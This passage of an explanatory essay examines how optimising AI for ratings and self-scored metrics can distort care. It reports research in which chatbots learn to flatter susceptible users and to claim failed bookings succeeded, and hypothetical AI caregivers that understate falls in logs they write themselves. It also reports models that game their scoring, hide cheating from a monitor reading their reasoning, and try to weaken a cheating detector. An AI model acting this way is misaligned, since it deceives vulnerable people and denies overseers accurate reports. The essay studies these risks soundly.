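A later study, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, covered 10,157 adults from the survey series that Fenton had used. Higher spending was again associated with higher satisfaction, but so was better physical and mental health. This makes it less likely that the satisfied patients in Fenton's study were simply sicker, though a small group of very ill patients who received close attention could still account for the extra deaths.

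Research on hospitals is more favourable to satisfaction scores. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues, who found that satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. The perioperative primer cites Tsai and colleagues, who found that major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher ratings, mainly because patients needed less care after discharge and fewer were readmitted. Patients can tell whether anyone explained their new tablets, and a good explanation may also help keep them out of hospital.

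High ratings often accompany good care, and Fenton's result is too uncertain to show that pleasing patients increases their risk of death. But these studies only compare existing patients and hospitals, so they can't show what happens when a program searches for whatever raises the rating.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes how it trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT:

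1. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text.
2. They train it on examples of ideal answers, which people or other models have written.
3. They give it a prompt and have it write answers.
4. They score each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
5. They adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeat the process with new prompts.

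People can't rate every answer an AI gives, so developers commonly train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. The AI can then earn a higher reward by being more helpful or by exploiting anything else that makes people approve.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' ratings. The researchers started with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones.

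Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the travel-booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure about doing something harmful, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

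The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so the chatbot's bad answers are not very surprising. A second experiment, using the therapy chats, is more troubling. Only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else properly. It could still identify them when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

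An AI rewarded for its average rating can score higher by flattering only the users who can be swayed. Suppose it has 1,000 users, and 20 of them can be swayed. Those 20 approve of honest answers 40% of the time and flattery 90% of the time. Of the other 980, 90% approve of honest answers and 30% approve of flattery. Being honest with everyone earns 89% approval on average, while flattering only the 20 earns 90%.

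| How the chatbot behaves | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 who can be swayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 882 | 8 | 890 |
| Flatters everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
| Flatters only the 20 | 882 | 18 | 900 |

The AI scores highest by flattering only the 20, but this raises approval by just one percentage point, to 90%. A manager who saw that change would have no reason to suspect that anyone had been harmed.

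Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only partly. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats. It also improved the chatbot's results on standard tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying about failed bookings.

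The experiments involved no real users and used models that were small even by 2024 standards. They show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with people too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

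The update had combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate how this might work, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If quality has a weight of 80% and liking 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.68. If each has a weight of 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

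Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Most of OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

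This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It also says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Sycophancy research in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on how sycophancy affects people. The researchers first gave 11 models requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful actions. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

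The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. After eight exchanges, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

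In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A label saying "I am a robot" would therefore probably not protect people from flattery.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so the differences may be larger than those between two ordinary products. The models tested included GPT-4o and others that are now old, and newer ones may produce less flattery. But people prefer being told they were right whichever model they use, so developers who train on ratings still have to counteract that preference.

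Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. The study looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

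Some users also depended on the chatbot for ordinary decisions, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some dismissed help from their families or therapists. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what people did after a conversation ended. The users who gave higher approval were not necessarily wrong to be pleased, since some may have wanted somebody else to decide.

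Sycophancy can also affect answers to factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

### A companion for a man with dementia

Suppose a developer trains a talking companion on ratings from people like an 82-year-old widower with dementia who lives alone. There seems to be no published study of such a system. The middle column of the table gives the nearest evidence from general chatbots, and the right column is inference.

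| Behaviour | What researchers observed | What the companion might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Models dropped correct answers when users disagreed (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*) | Accept his claim that he hasn't had his tablet, so that he takes a second one |
| Flattering | Models endorsed users' actions more than people did, and users rated endorsement higher (Cheng and colleagues) | Tell him he is still a safe driver |
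| Avoiding unwelcome truths | A chatbot hid a failed booking from simulated users (Williams and colleagues) | Fail to reach his daughter and tell him she got the message |
| Fostering reliance | People were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Suggest that it understands him better than his sister does |
| Asking at a good moment | No direct evidence, though a chatbot steered simulated users away from a task that would earn a bad rating (Williams and colleagues) | Ask for a rating just after his favourite song |

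Dementia would make several of these easier. If his daughter never rings back, he may not connect this with what the companion told him on Tuesday, so he never gives it a bad rating for the lie. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot had to pick out a gullible 2% of users. The share who could be swayed would probably be much larger among people with dementia, and the companion might learn to mislead nearly everyone. That would be easier to catch than harm to a few, if somebody checked the conversations rather than the ratings.

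An AI companion could raise its satisfaction score just by changing when it asks for a rating, without improving the life of the man it cares for. Suppose he is content 60% of the time and gives five stars, and is upset or confused the rest of the time and gives two. If the companion asks at random moments, its average will be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 stars. If it learns to ask only when he is content, its average will be 5.

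Some of what looks like sycophancy may be kindness. Suppose a man forgets that his wife has died and asks every evening when she will be home. Telling him the truth each time could make him grieve all over again, so a good carer might ask what he misses about her or get out the wedding photographs. An AI companion that says "she'll be back soon" could earn just as good a rating, but it might leave him waiting at the window. Only someone who knows the man and sees how the rest of his evening goes can tell these answers apart.

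His reactions still matter. If he shouts at the companion or unplugs it, the developer ought to know, since that may be his only way of saying he doesn't want it. His displeasure is probably more informative than his approval, because training a program to please him is less likely to produce it.

### What "95% less lonely" means

Companies already use satisfaction and engagement figures to advertise companions. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, the tabletop device that New York State gave to older people. The company's *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) claims that the programme "has resulted in a 95% reduction in loneliness". Greg Olsen, the acting director of the state's Office for the Aging, had told Fortune (2023) that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness, which is a different claim.

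Suppose 100 people each score 50 on a loneliness questionnaire, where higher means lonelier. A year later, 95 of them score 48 and the other five still score 50. 95% of them are less lonely, but the average score has fallen by only 1.9 points, or about 4%. The New York result may have been much better than this, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how much less lonely people became.

Even Olsen's version doesn't show that ElliQ caused the improvement. His office chose socially isolated people, and people who join a programme when they are especially lonely will often be less lonely later anyway. Users may also have felt grateful for a free device, and the office that gave it to them had an interest in good news. The result also depends on who answered. If half of 800 people had stopped using the device and only the other half had replied, 95% of the replies would represent 380 people, or 47.5%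 of those who started. There is no evidence that this many dropped out, but the 95% figure alone can't rule it out. ICAA's *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023) describes the pilot's wellbeing data as unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check.

Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* points out that no blood test can detect loneliness, and recommends giving people a standard questionnaire, such as the UCLA loneliness scale, repeatedly. This is much better than asking once whether they feel less lonely, but a study would still need a comparison group to separate the device's effect from changes that would have happened without it.

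Engagement figures avoid some of these problems because the device records them. Fortune reports an average of 33.6 interactions a day, and Intuition Robotics reports more than 30 a day, six days a week, three-quarters of them related to wellbeing. These figures suggest that many people kept using ElliQ, which is an achievement for a device of this kind, but they don't show whether the conversations replaced silence, television or phone calls to a friend.

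ElliQ also starts conversations itself, so the total partly depends on how often its makers have it speak. If a developer rewarded a companion for interactions, it could raise its score by speaking to the widower more often, even if he told it to leave him alone, because that reply might also count as an interaction.

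## How are care records falsified, and would an AI do it?

When a companion device counts its own conversations, its maker will advertise that count. American nursing homes likewise report their own residents' falls, but hospitals record the serious ones when they bill for treating them, so investigators can check how many of these the homes left out.

### Falls missing from the assessments

The finding that nursing homes left 43% of serious falls out of their assessments comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). The investigators worked in three steps:

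1. They searched Medicare's hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for admissions coded as both a fall and a major injury.
2. For each admission, they looked for the assessment that a nursing home must complete when a resident leaves for hospital, dated within a day of the admission.
3. They checked whether that assessment recorded at least one fall with major injury.

*Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) identified 42,864 falls among 41,508 residents. It excluded 628 falls because the only matching assessment was of another type. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of the remaining 42,236.

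Reporting was worst in the homes that looked safest. Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0% to 2% of long-stay residents) had left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims, compared with about one-third for homes with the highest rates (5% or more). One large home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three of them. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had an overall rating of five stars.

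Leaving falls out of the records lowers a home's published fall rate. Suppose two homes each have 100 long-stay residents, and six residents in each home have a serious fall. If one home records two of them and the other records four, their published rates are 2% and 4%. The home that missed more falls looks safer to a family choosing between the two, whether its staff hid the falls or forgot to record them.

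Medicare accepted the investigators' recommendations to make the homes' data more accurate and to check whether other measures needed similar fixes. The HHS Office of Inspector General still lists both as unimplemented.

Home health agencies also underreport falls. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) covered 39,900 serious falls between July 2020 and June 2021, and agencies had failed to report 55% of them. Agencies with low published fall rates failed to report 78%, compared with 43% for those with high rates. The investigators could not find an assessment for another 5,757 falls, and counting those as unreported would raise the overall share to 61%.

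*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) examined 150,828 falls from 2011 to 2015. It counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the homes could easily have learned about the falls. They still reported only 57.5% of them.

Sanghavi and colleagues also calculated each home's fall rate from hospital claims and compared it with the published rate. The correlation was 0.22, so one rate accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Even perfect reporting would not have made the two rates identical, because they cover slightly different groups of residents. But a family using the published rate to choose the safer of two homes would have done little better than chance.

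### Concealment, carelessness or confusion?

An unreported fall appears in the data as a zero instead of a one, whether a manager omitted it to protect the home's rating or a nurse missed it while filling in the form at the end of a double shift. The HHS Office of Inspector General states that it did not determine why homes failed to report falls.

The rules can also confuse honest staff. A nurse may send a resident to hospital with what looks like a bruised hip and learn only later that it was broken. Quality Insights, an American organisation that advises care providers, explains that the home must then amend the assessment, but that a fracture doesn't count as a fall injury if doctors confirm that disease caused it.

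Some patterns look suspicious at first but have innocent explanations as well. The innocent explanations in the table are partly inference.

| Pattern | If homes are hiding falls | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Homes reported 94.3% of serious falls from the month before a resident arrived, but 57.5% of those during the stay (Sanghavi and colleagues) | Nobody blames a home for a fall that happened elsewhere | Staff ask families about falls at admission, but the form at discharge gets less attention |
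| For-profit homes missed 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33% (HHS Office of Inspector General) | Owners have more to gain from a good rating | For-profit homes may have fewer nurses to do the paperwork |
| Homes missed 54% of falls among short-stay residents and 27% among long-stay residents (HHS Office of Inspector General) | Hard to explain, because only the long-stay measure counts towards the star rating | Staff know long-stay residents better |

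The third pattern is the best evidence against deliberate concealment as the main cause. If homes were mostly trying to protect their star ratings, we would expect them to have hidden the long-stay falls first. The home care figures are further evidence. In the year that study covered, the falls measure affected neither an agency's stars nor its payment, and Medicare had not yet published it. Agencies may have known that publication was coming, but they had little immediate reason to lie.

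*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) looked for a general habit of concealment by comparing homes' reporting of falls and severe pressure ulcers. Across 13,179 homes, staff reported 60.0% of the falls and 67.7% of the ulcers. States that were good at reporting falls tended to be worse at reporting ulcers, whereas a general habit of concealment should reduce reporting of both. Homes were more accurate about whichever problem they saw more often, which fits poor routines better than deliberate concealment.

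Their results also show that accurate reporting is possible. Staff reported an average of 94.3% of falls in the best-reporting 30% of homes and 33.0% in the worst-reporting 31%. The worst-reporting homes had slightly higher quality ratings, 3.69 stars against 3.52.

Some homes could be hiding falls, and the first pattern naturally raises that suspicion. Sanghavi and colleagues also found that staff often recorded a fall but not the serious injury. Among white long-stay residents, for instance, homes recorded some kind of fall in 82.8% of cases but a major injury in only 64.5%. Either staff didn't yet know how bad the injury was or they played it down. To tell which, an investigator would need evidence besides the counts, such as a manager's instructions or a nurse's testimony.

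### Inflated ratings and convenient diagnoses

In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) looked for deliberate inflation in the overall star ratings of 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013. At that time, Medicare started with a home's inspection rating, then added a star for each five-star rating the home earned on its self-reported staffing and quality figures, and subtracted one for each one-star rating. A home with three stars from its inspectors could therefore reach five through figures it reported itself.

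Homes with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, and those with three made $10.44. For a home with 100 residents, the difference is about $235,000 a year. That figure overstates what a home could gain by cheating, because better homes may be more profitable for other reasons. Still, the homes with the most to gain were more likely to raise their rating through the figures they reported themselves.

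Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%. The distribution of inspection ratings did not change, but it would have stayed the same even if every home had improved, because Medicare awards inspection stars by ranking homes within each state.

The comparison with complaints is more convincing. Homes that gained the extra stars mostly did not have fewer complaints than other homes with the same inspection rating, as they should have if the stars reflected better care. A home's self-reported ratings also had a correlation of −0.094 with its inspection the following year, so inspectors did not see the improvement either.

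Han and colleagues estimated how many homes had cheated by picking out 1,345 yearly records that they considered honest, because the home's own figures had not raised its rating and it had few complaints. They used these to predict the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033 records. The actual rating was higher than predicted in 184 cases, or 6%. With a slightly looser test, the number rose to 379. According to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*, the later published version of the study put the share of homes that inflated their figures between 6% and 8.5%.

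These estimates depend heavily on who counts as honest. The definition excluded any home that gained a star by really hiring more nurses. None of the 184 was caught lying, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they could only infer inflation. Medicare has since replaced the homes' own staffing figures with payroll data. Sanghavi and colleagues cite a comparison of the two that found signs of manipulation around the time of inspections.

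Homes can also improve a figure by changing who counts in it. Medicare publishes the share of residents who receive antipsychotic drugs because homes have used them to quieten people with dementia, for whom they are dangerous. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia and a few other conditions that the drugs properly treat. If 20 of a home's 100 residents take an antipsychotic, its rate is 20%. If a doctor then records schizophrenia for ten of those 20, the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, even though no resident's medication has changed.

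The HHS Office of Inspector General raised concerns about such diagnoses in 2021. A false diagnosis can do more harm than an unreported fall, because it stays in the person's records and may affect how every later doctor treats her.

In home care, an accurate record can cost money. Under Oldham's contract, this happens when a worker logs 25 minutes for a half-hour visit. She could avoid the loss by sitting in her car for five minutes before she scans the tag.

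### When the AI caregiver writes the record

In all these cases, a person filled in the form. An AI caregiver that monitors someone usually creates the record as it works, and falls could be left out of that record in three different ways.

The simplest way for falls to go missing from an AI's records is for the provider to set the system up to leave them out. Suppose a fall detector logs a fall only after someone has been on the floor for a set time, and that in a month with ten falls, six people get up within two minutes. With the delay set at ten seconds, the detector may log all ten falls, but at two minutes it logs only four. The manager might choose the longer delay to spare his staff false alarms or to improve his figures, and the log would be the same in either case. Even if he meant to deceive, the software would have no part in it.

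The second case can arise even if nobody wants fewer falls on record. Suppose a developer trains software to fill in the assessments, using ones that nursing homes completed in the past. The software learns to predict what staff would have written, which is not always what happened.

The inspector general's figures show how this could make matters worse. Assuming that each person fell about once, about 39 of every 100 serious falls were among long-stay residents and 61 were among short-stay residents. Staff reported 73% of the long-stay residents' falls and 46% of the short-stay residents' falls. Suppose the software can tell that a serious fall has happened and how long the resident has been in the home, but nothing else that would help it guess whether staff recorded the fall. Suppose also that the developer compares two versions of the software.

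| Version | Falls it records out of 100 | Cases in which it agrees with the old records |
|---|---|---|
| Records every fall | 100 | 56 |
| Records long-stay falls only | 39 | 61 |

The first version is right every time, but the developer would reject it because it matches the old records less often than the second, which gives the more likely answer for each group. Staff usually recorded long-stay residents' falls and usually missed short-stay residents' falls, so the second version records every fall by a long-stay resident and none by a short-stay resident. The nurses had recorded 56 of the 100 falls, and this version, trained to imitate them, records 39.

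Software could also learn to record falls less often for Asian and Black patients if it picked up on race, even indirectly. In the home care study, agencies failed to report 66% of falls among Asian patients, 65% among Black patients and 54% among white patients.

In the third case the system learns to affect what is logged because it earns a reward for doing so. Suppose a developer rewards a monitor for low fall counts and the monitor writes the log. Then:

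recorded falls = actual falls × share recorded

If ten falls happen and 57% are recorded, the count is 5.7. An exercise programme that prevented 23% of falls, the average in the Cochrane review, would lower it to 4.4. Recording only 40% of the ten falls would lower it to 4.0 immediately, without the exercise programme. Without inventing anything, the monitor could describe a fall as "sat down on the floor", or ask a woman "You're all right, aren't you?" and log her polite "yes" as no injury. If entries like these had earned a higher reward in training, it would make more of them.

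A learned habit of writing reassuring notes is the manipulation that Manheim and Garrabrant describe as a causal Goodhart effect. It is harder to check than the first two cases, where an inspector can look up a detector's settings and a researcher can compare a classifier's training data with hospital claims. The habit has no setting to look up, and the developer may not know it exists.

### Do capable models exploit their scoring?

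There seems to be no published case of an AI caregiver that learned to falsify its own record, and no published test of whether one would. The evidence comes from developers' and independent evaluators' fairly detailed reports of reward hacking by general-purpose models, mostly on programming tasks.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat to get a high score in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought this was probably because the model could see exactly how the first set would be scored. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten, so a model that answers correctly about cheating may still cheat.

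Punishing a model for visible signs of cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), OpenAI used a second model to read the working notes a model writes before it acts. The notes often showed that the model meant to cheat on a programming task. When the researchers penalised the model for such notes, it cheated somewhat less at first, but with enough training it went on cheating and stopped mentioning it in the notes. A care company that penalised its AI for suspicious entries in the care log might likewise see fewer of those entries while the AI went on falsifying records.

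It is less clear whether a habit of cheating learned in programming would carry over to other work. Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to those tasks. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The experiment shows that the habit can spread, but Anthropic had set out to produce the habit in the first place.

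There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to care. Developers have since replaced the models in these reports, and the newer ones may cheat more or less often. Programming also suits reward hacking unusually well. A program scores each attempt within minutes, so a model can make thousands of attempts in training and learn which shortcuts work. A fall monitor gets its score at the end of the month, has far fewer ways to act, and works among people who may notice if it records no falls on a night when a resident got a black eye.

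However, METR thought it mattered most whether the AI could see how it was scored, and an AI caregiver easily could. If it writes the fall log and is rewarded based on the fall count, it can see its score and change it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings had less access than this but still learned to report a failed booking as a success.

Whether an AI would falsify care records depends on how the developer trains it and what it is allowed to write. A device that plays a fixed reminder and logs the time cannot learn to falsify anything. A general-purpose model that writes care notes but was never rewarded on them is unlikely to skew them unless somebody tells it to keep the numbers down. If a developer spent months training a capable model on counts that the model wrote itself and nobody checked, the model would probably learn to falsify them.

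### Could automatic records be more honest?

Automatic records could also make concealment much harder. Nursing staff left out thousands of serious falls when no AI was involved. A sensor can log a fall even when workers are tired after a double shift or worried about their manager's reaction. It can record the exact time of a fall at 3 a.m. that no worker saw, and keep a copy of every later change to the entry.

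An inspector can also test a machine in ways that would be impractical with people. She could drop a weighted dummy in front of the detector 100 times and count the entries. If it logged 97 of the falls, she would know roughly how far to trust it, at least for falls that looked like the dummy's. Nurses would behave differently if they knew she was watching, whereas a simple detector would not. (A more capable model might, if it could recognise a test.)

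Payroll data are a modest precedent because a home can misstate its staffing more easily on a form than in the records it uses to pay wages. Electronic visit monitoring has a similar advantage over paper timesheets.

But the hospital claims exposed the missing falls because the nursing homes didn't produce them. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that hospitals and nursing homes have separate administrative processes and incentives, so a hospital has no reason to leave out a broken hip to protect a home's rating. An automatic log lacks this independence if the provider owns the sensors, chooses the settings and buys the AI that summarises the results. Requiring the provider to keep the original sensor data would help, because an inspector could then compare them with the summary.

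Independent records exist only for some kinds of harm. A woman's broken hip will appear in the hospital's claims, but a bruised arm or three requests to be left alone will not. If the AI caregiver logs "pleasant conversation, 20 minutes", the only other witness is the woman, who may not remember what happened.

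## Does an AI distort care more than a human carer would?

Human carers also leave things out of the record, sometimes because they have been kinder than the rules allow. *Putting patients first* (Hertzberg, Magelssen and Heggestad, 2024) describes two Norwegian home care workers whose manager reprimanded staff for giving care outside a patient's official plan. The two workers gave it anyway and didn't write it down. "You can't just walk away when someone is crying," said one of them, Emilia (a pseudonym). An AI caregiver that didn't give this extra care could do more harm than Emilia while working to the same target.

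### How human carers soften bad targets

Hertzberg spent 41 days with home care staff in three municipalities. Their work lists allowed two minutes for giving medicine and ten for a shower. All six of the workers she followed gave more care than the plans called for. In two of the municipalities, managers left the details to the staff, who treated the times as a rough guide and took over each other's patients when a visit ran long. One nurse, Ida, bought food for patients whose fridges were empty, sometimes with her own money, although the rules forbade it.

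English workers do similar things in extra care housing, where older people have their own flats with care staff on site. Cameron, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *‘You have got to stick to your times’*, interviewed 20 care workers and seven managers at four such schemes. Each worker started her shift with a sheet that set the time, tasks and length of every visit. Workers still did "favours", mostly in their own time. One took in a resident's washing while the resident was in hospital, and another helped a man with dementia to decorate a cake. Home health aides in *We just get paid for 12 hours a day* also described staying past their paid hours because a frail client needed them.

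These studies show that the habit exists, but not how common it is or how much it helps. Managers chose the six Norwegian workers, who knew a researcher was watching. Some relatives in Dalgarno and colleagues' survey had a different experience. One said carers had so little time to help a person with dementia eat or use the toilet that she often had to do much of the work after they left.

Informal kindness can also do harm. Hertzberg and colleagues warn that it can contribute to burnout and hide real shortages. A patient coordinator told them that city hall allocates staff according to the statistics, so if Emilia spends an unrecorded half hour with a patient, the planned time appears to have been enough. A team leader in Cameron's study thought it unfair to charge one resident for shopping and do another's for free. Sometimes carers do extra work because they feel pressured to. *Characteristics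 of Elderly Care Work That Influence Care Workers’ Turnover Intentions* describes home care workers who washed the whole family's clothes and bathed puppies, because families could ask for a different worker if one refused.

Even so, Emilia's patient was better off with Emilia than with a machine that had learned only to finish on time. Such a machine would also behave the same way everywhere. Suppose 40 of an agency's 2,000 clients are upset at the end of a visit on a typical day. If human workers stay with 30 of them, they leave ten alone. The machine would leave all 40, every day, until somebody noticed. But its developer could then correct it in every home at once, whereas the agency would have to persuade its workers one by one.

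### Searching harder for a high score

An AI system can also try far more ways to raise a score than a care worker can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of what this does. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller models to predict the large model's preferences, used these imperfect copies to improve a chatbot's answers, and then checked with the gold model whether the answers had really improved.

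One method was to have the chatbot write n answers and keep the one that the copy scored highest. The gold score followed this formula:

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here d is how far selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones, a is how fast the answers improve at first, and b is how fast that improvement wears off. The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3.

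| Answers compared | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The copy's score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop at 43. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. When they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning instead, the true reward again rose and then fell, but the formula had ln d in place of the second d.

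Random error of the kind in the best-of-100 calculation can't explain the fall, because the true value in that calculation never stopped rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the copy learned from. They also compared two sizes of chatbot and found that the larger one exploited the copy's mistakes no more than the smaller one did.

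In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing, and trained systems of different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, more capable systems did worse at what the reward was meant to measure. In four of those cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the system passed a certain size.

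In one traffic simulation, an AI system controlled a car joining a busy motorway. It was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, a proxy for short journeys. Smaller systems let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. A program that schedules care visits and is rewarded for average punctuality might similarly leave one remote client waiting all morning. A pilot with a less capable program might not reveal this problem.

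The insulin simulation is the closest to care. Larger systems reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their goal was to minimize costs for a patient with little money. A patient who could afford the insulin might have been happy with the result.

With the other four rewards, pursuing the proxy did not reduce the true reward. In one version of the video game, for example, the system earned its reward by surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger systems flew better, survived longer and usually also scored more points.

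### What later experiments changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, confirmed the first part of Gao's curve and added a limit that depends on how much feedback the developer has collected:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

K is the amount of optimisation (d squared in Gao's notation), and M is the number of times somebody compared two answers and chose the better one. Once K passes log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Because of the logarithm and the square root, the maximum gain rises very slowly with more feedback. If the gain were exactly proportional to this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum by only about 40%.

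A company with a few hundred ratings from people who receive care should therefore optimise much less than its computers allow. However, Aouad and colleagues again used a model in place of people and have not yet tested the limit with human ratings. Collecting new ratings as the system changes also helps, but each new round brings less improvement, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

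The true reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing by it does no damage. In other cases, the true reward never rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. The model had learned to fill its answers with citations and legal jargon. A program that writes care plans could presumably learn to fill them with words like "dignity" and "choice" in the same way.

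Newer research is mixed on whether more capable systems game their rewards more. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the best models had some gap. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning to improve reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open-source models.

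The two results are compatible. A stronger model can more often do the job properly, so it needs shortcuts less, but training it on a score reinforces the shortcuts that raise that score. Further training may not remove them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models of several sizes in simple text-based worlds and found that they settled on a rewarding shortcut before ever trying the safe behaviour. More reinforcement learning then gave them no incentive to look for it.

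These experiments studied chatbots, programs and games. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, warns that some of the most striking results come from artificial training that may not resemble ordinary development. The experiments are good evidence that optimising hard for a poor score can go wrong, but they can't show how often an AI caregiver would do worse than a person.

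### Tireless machines and cheap time

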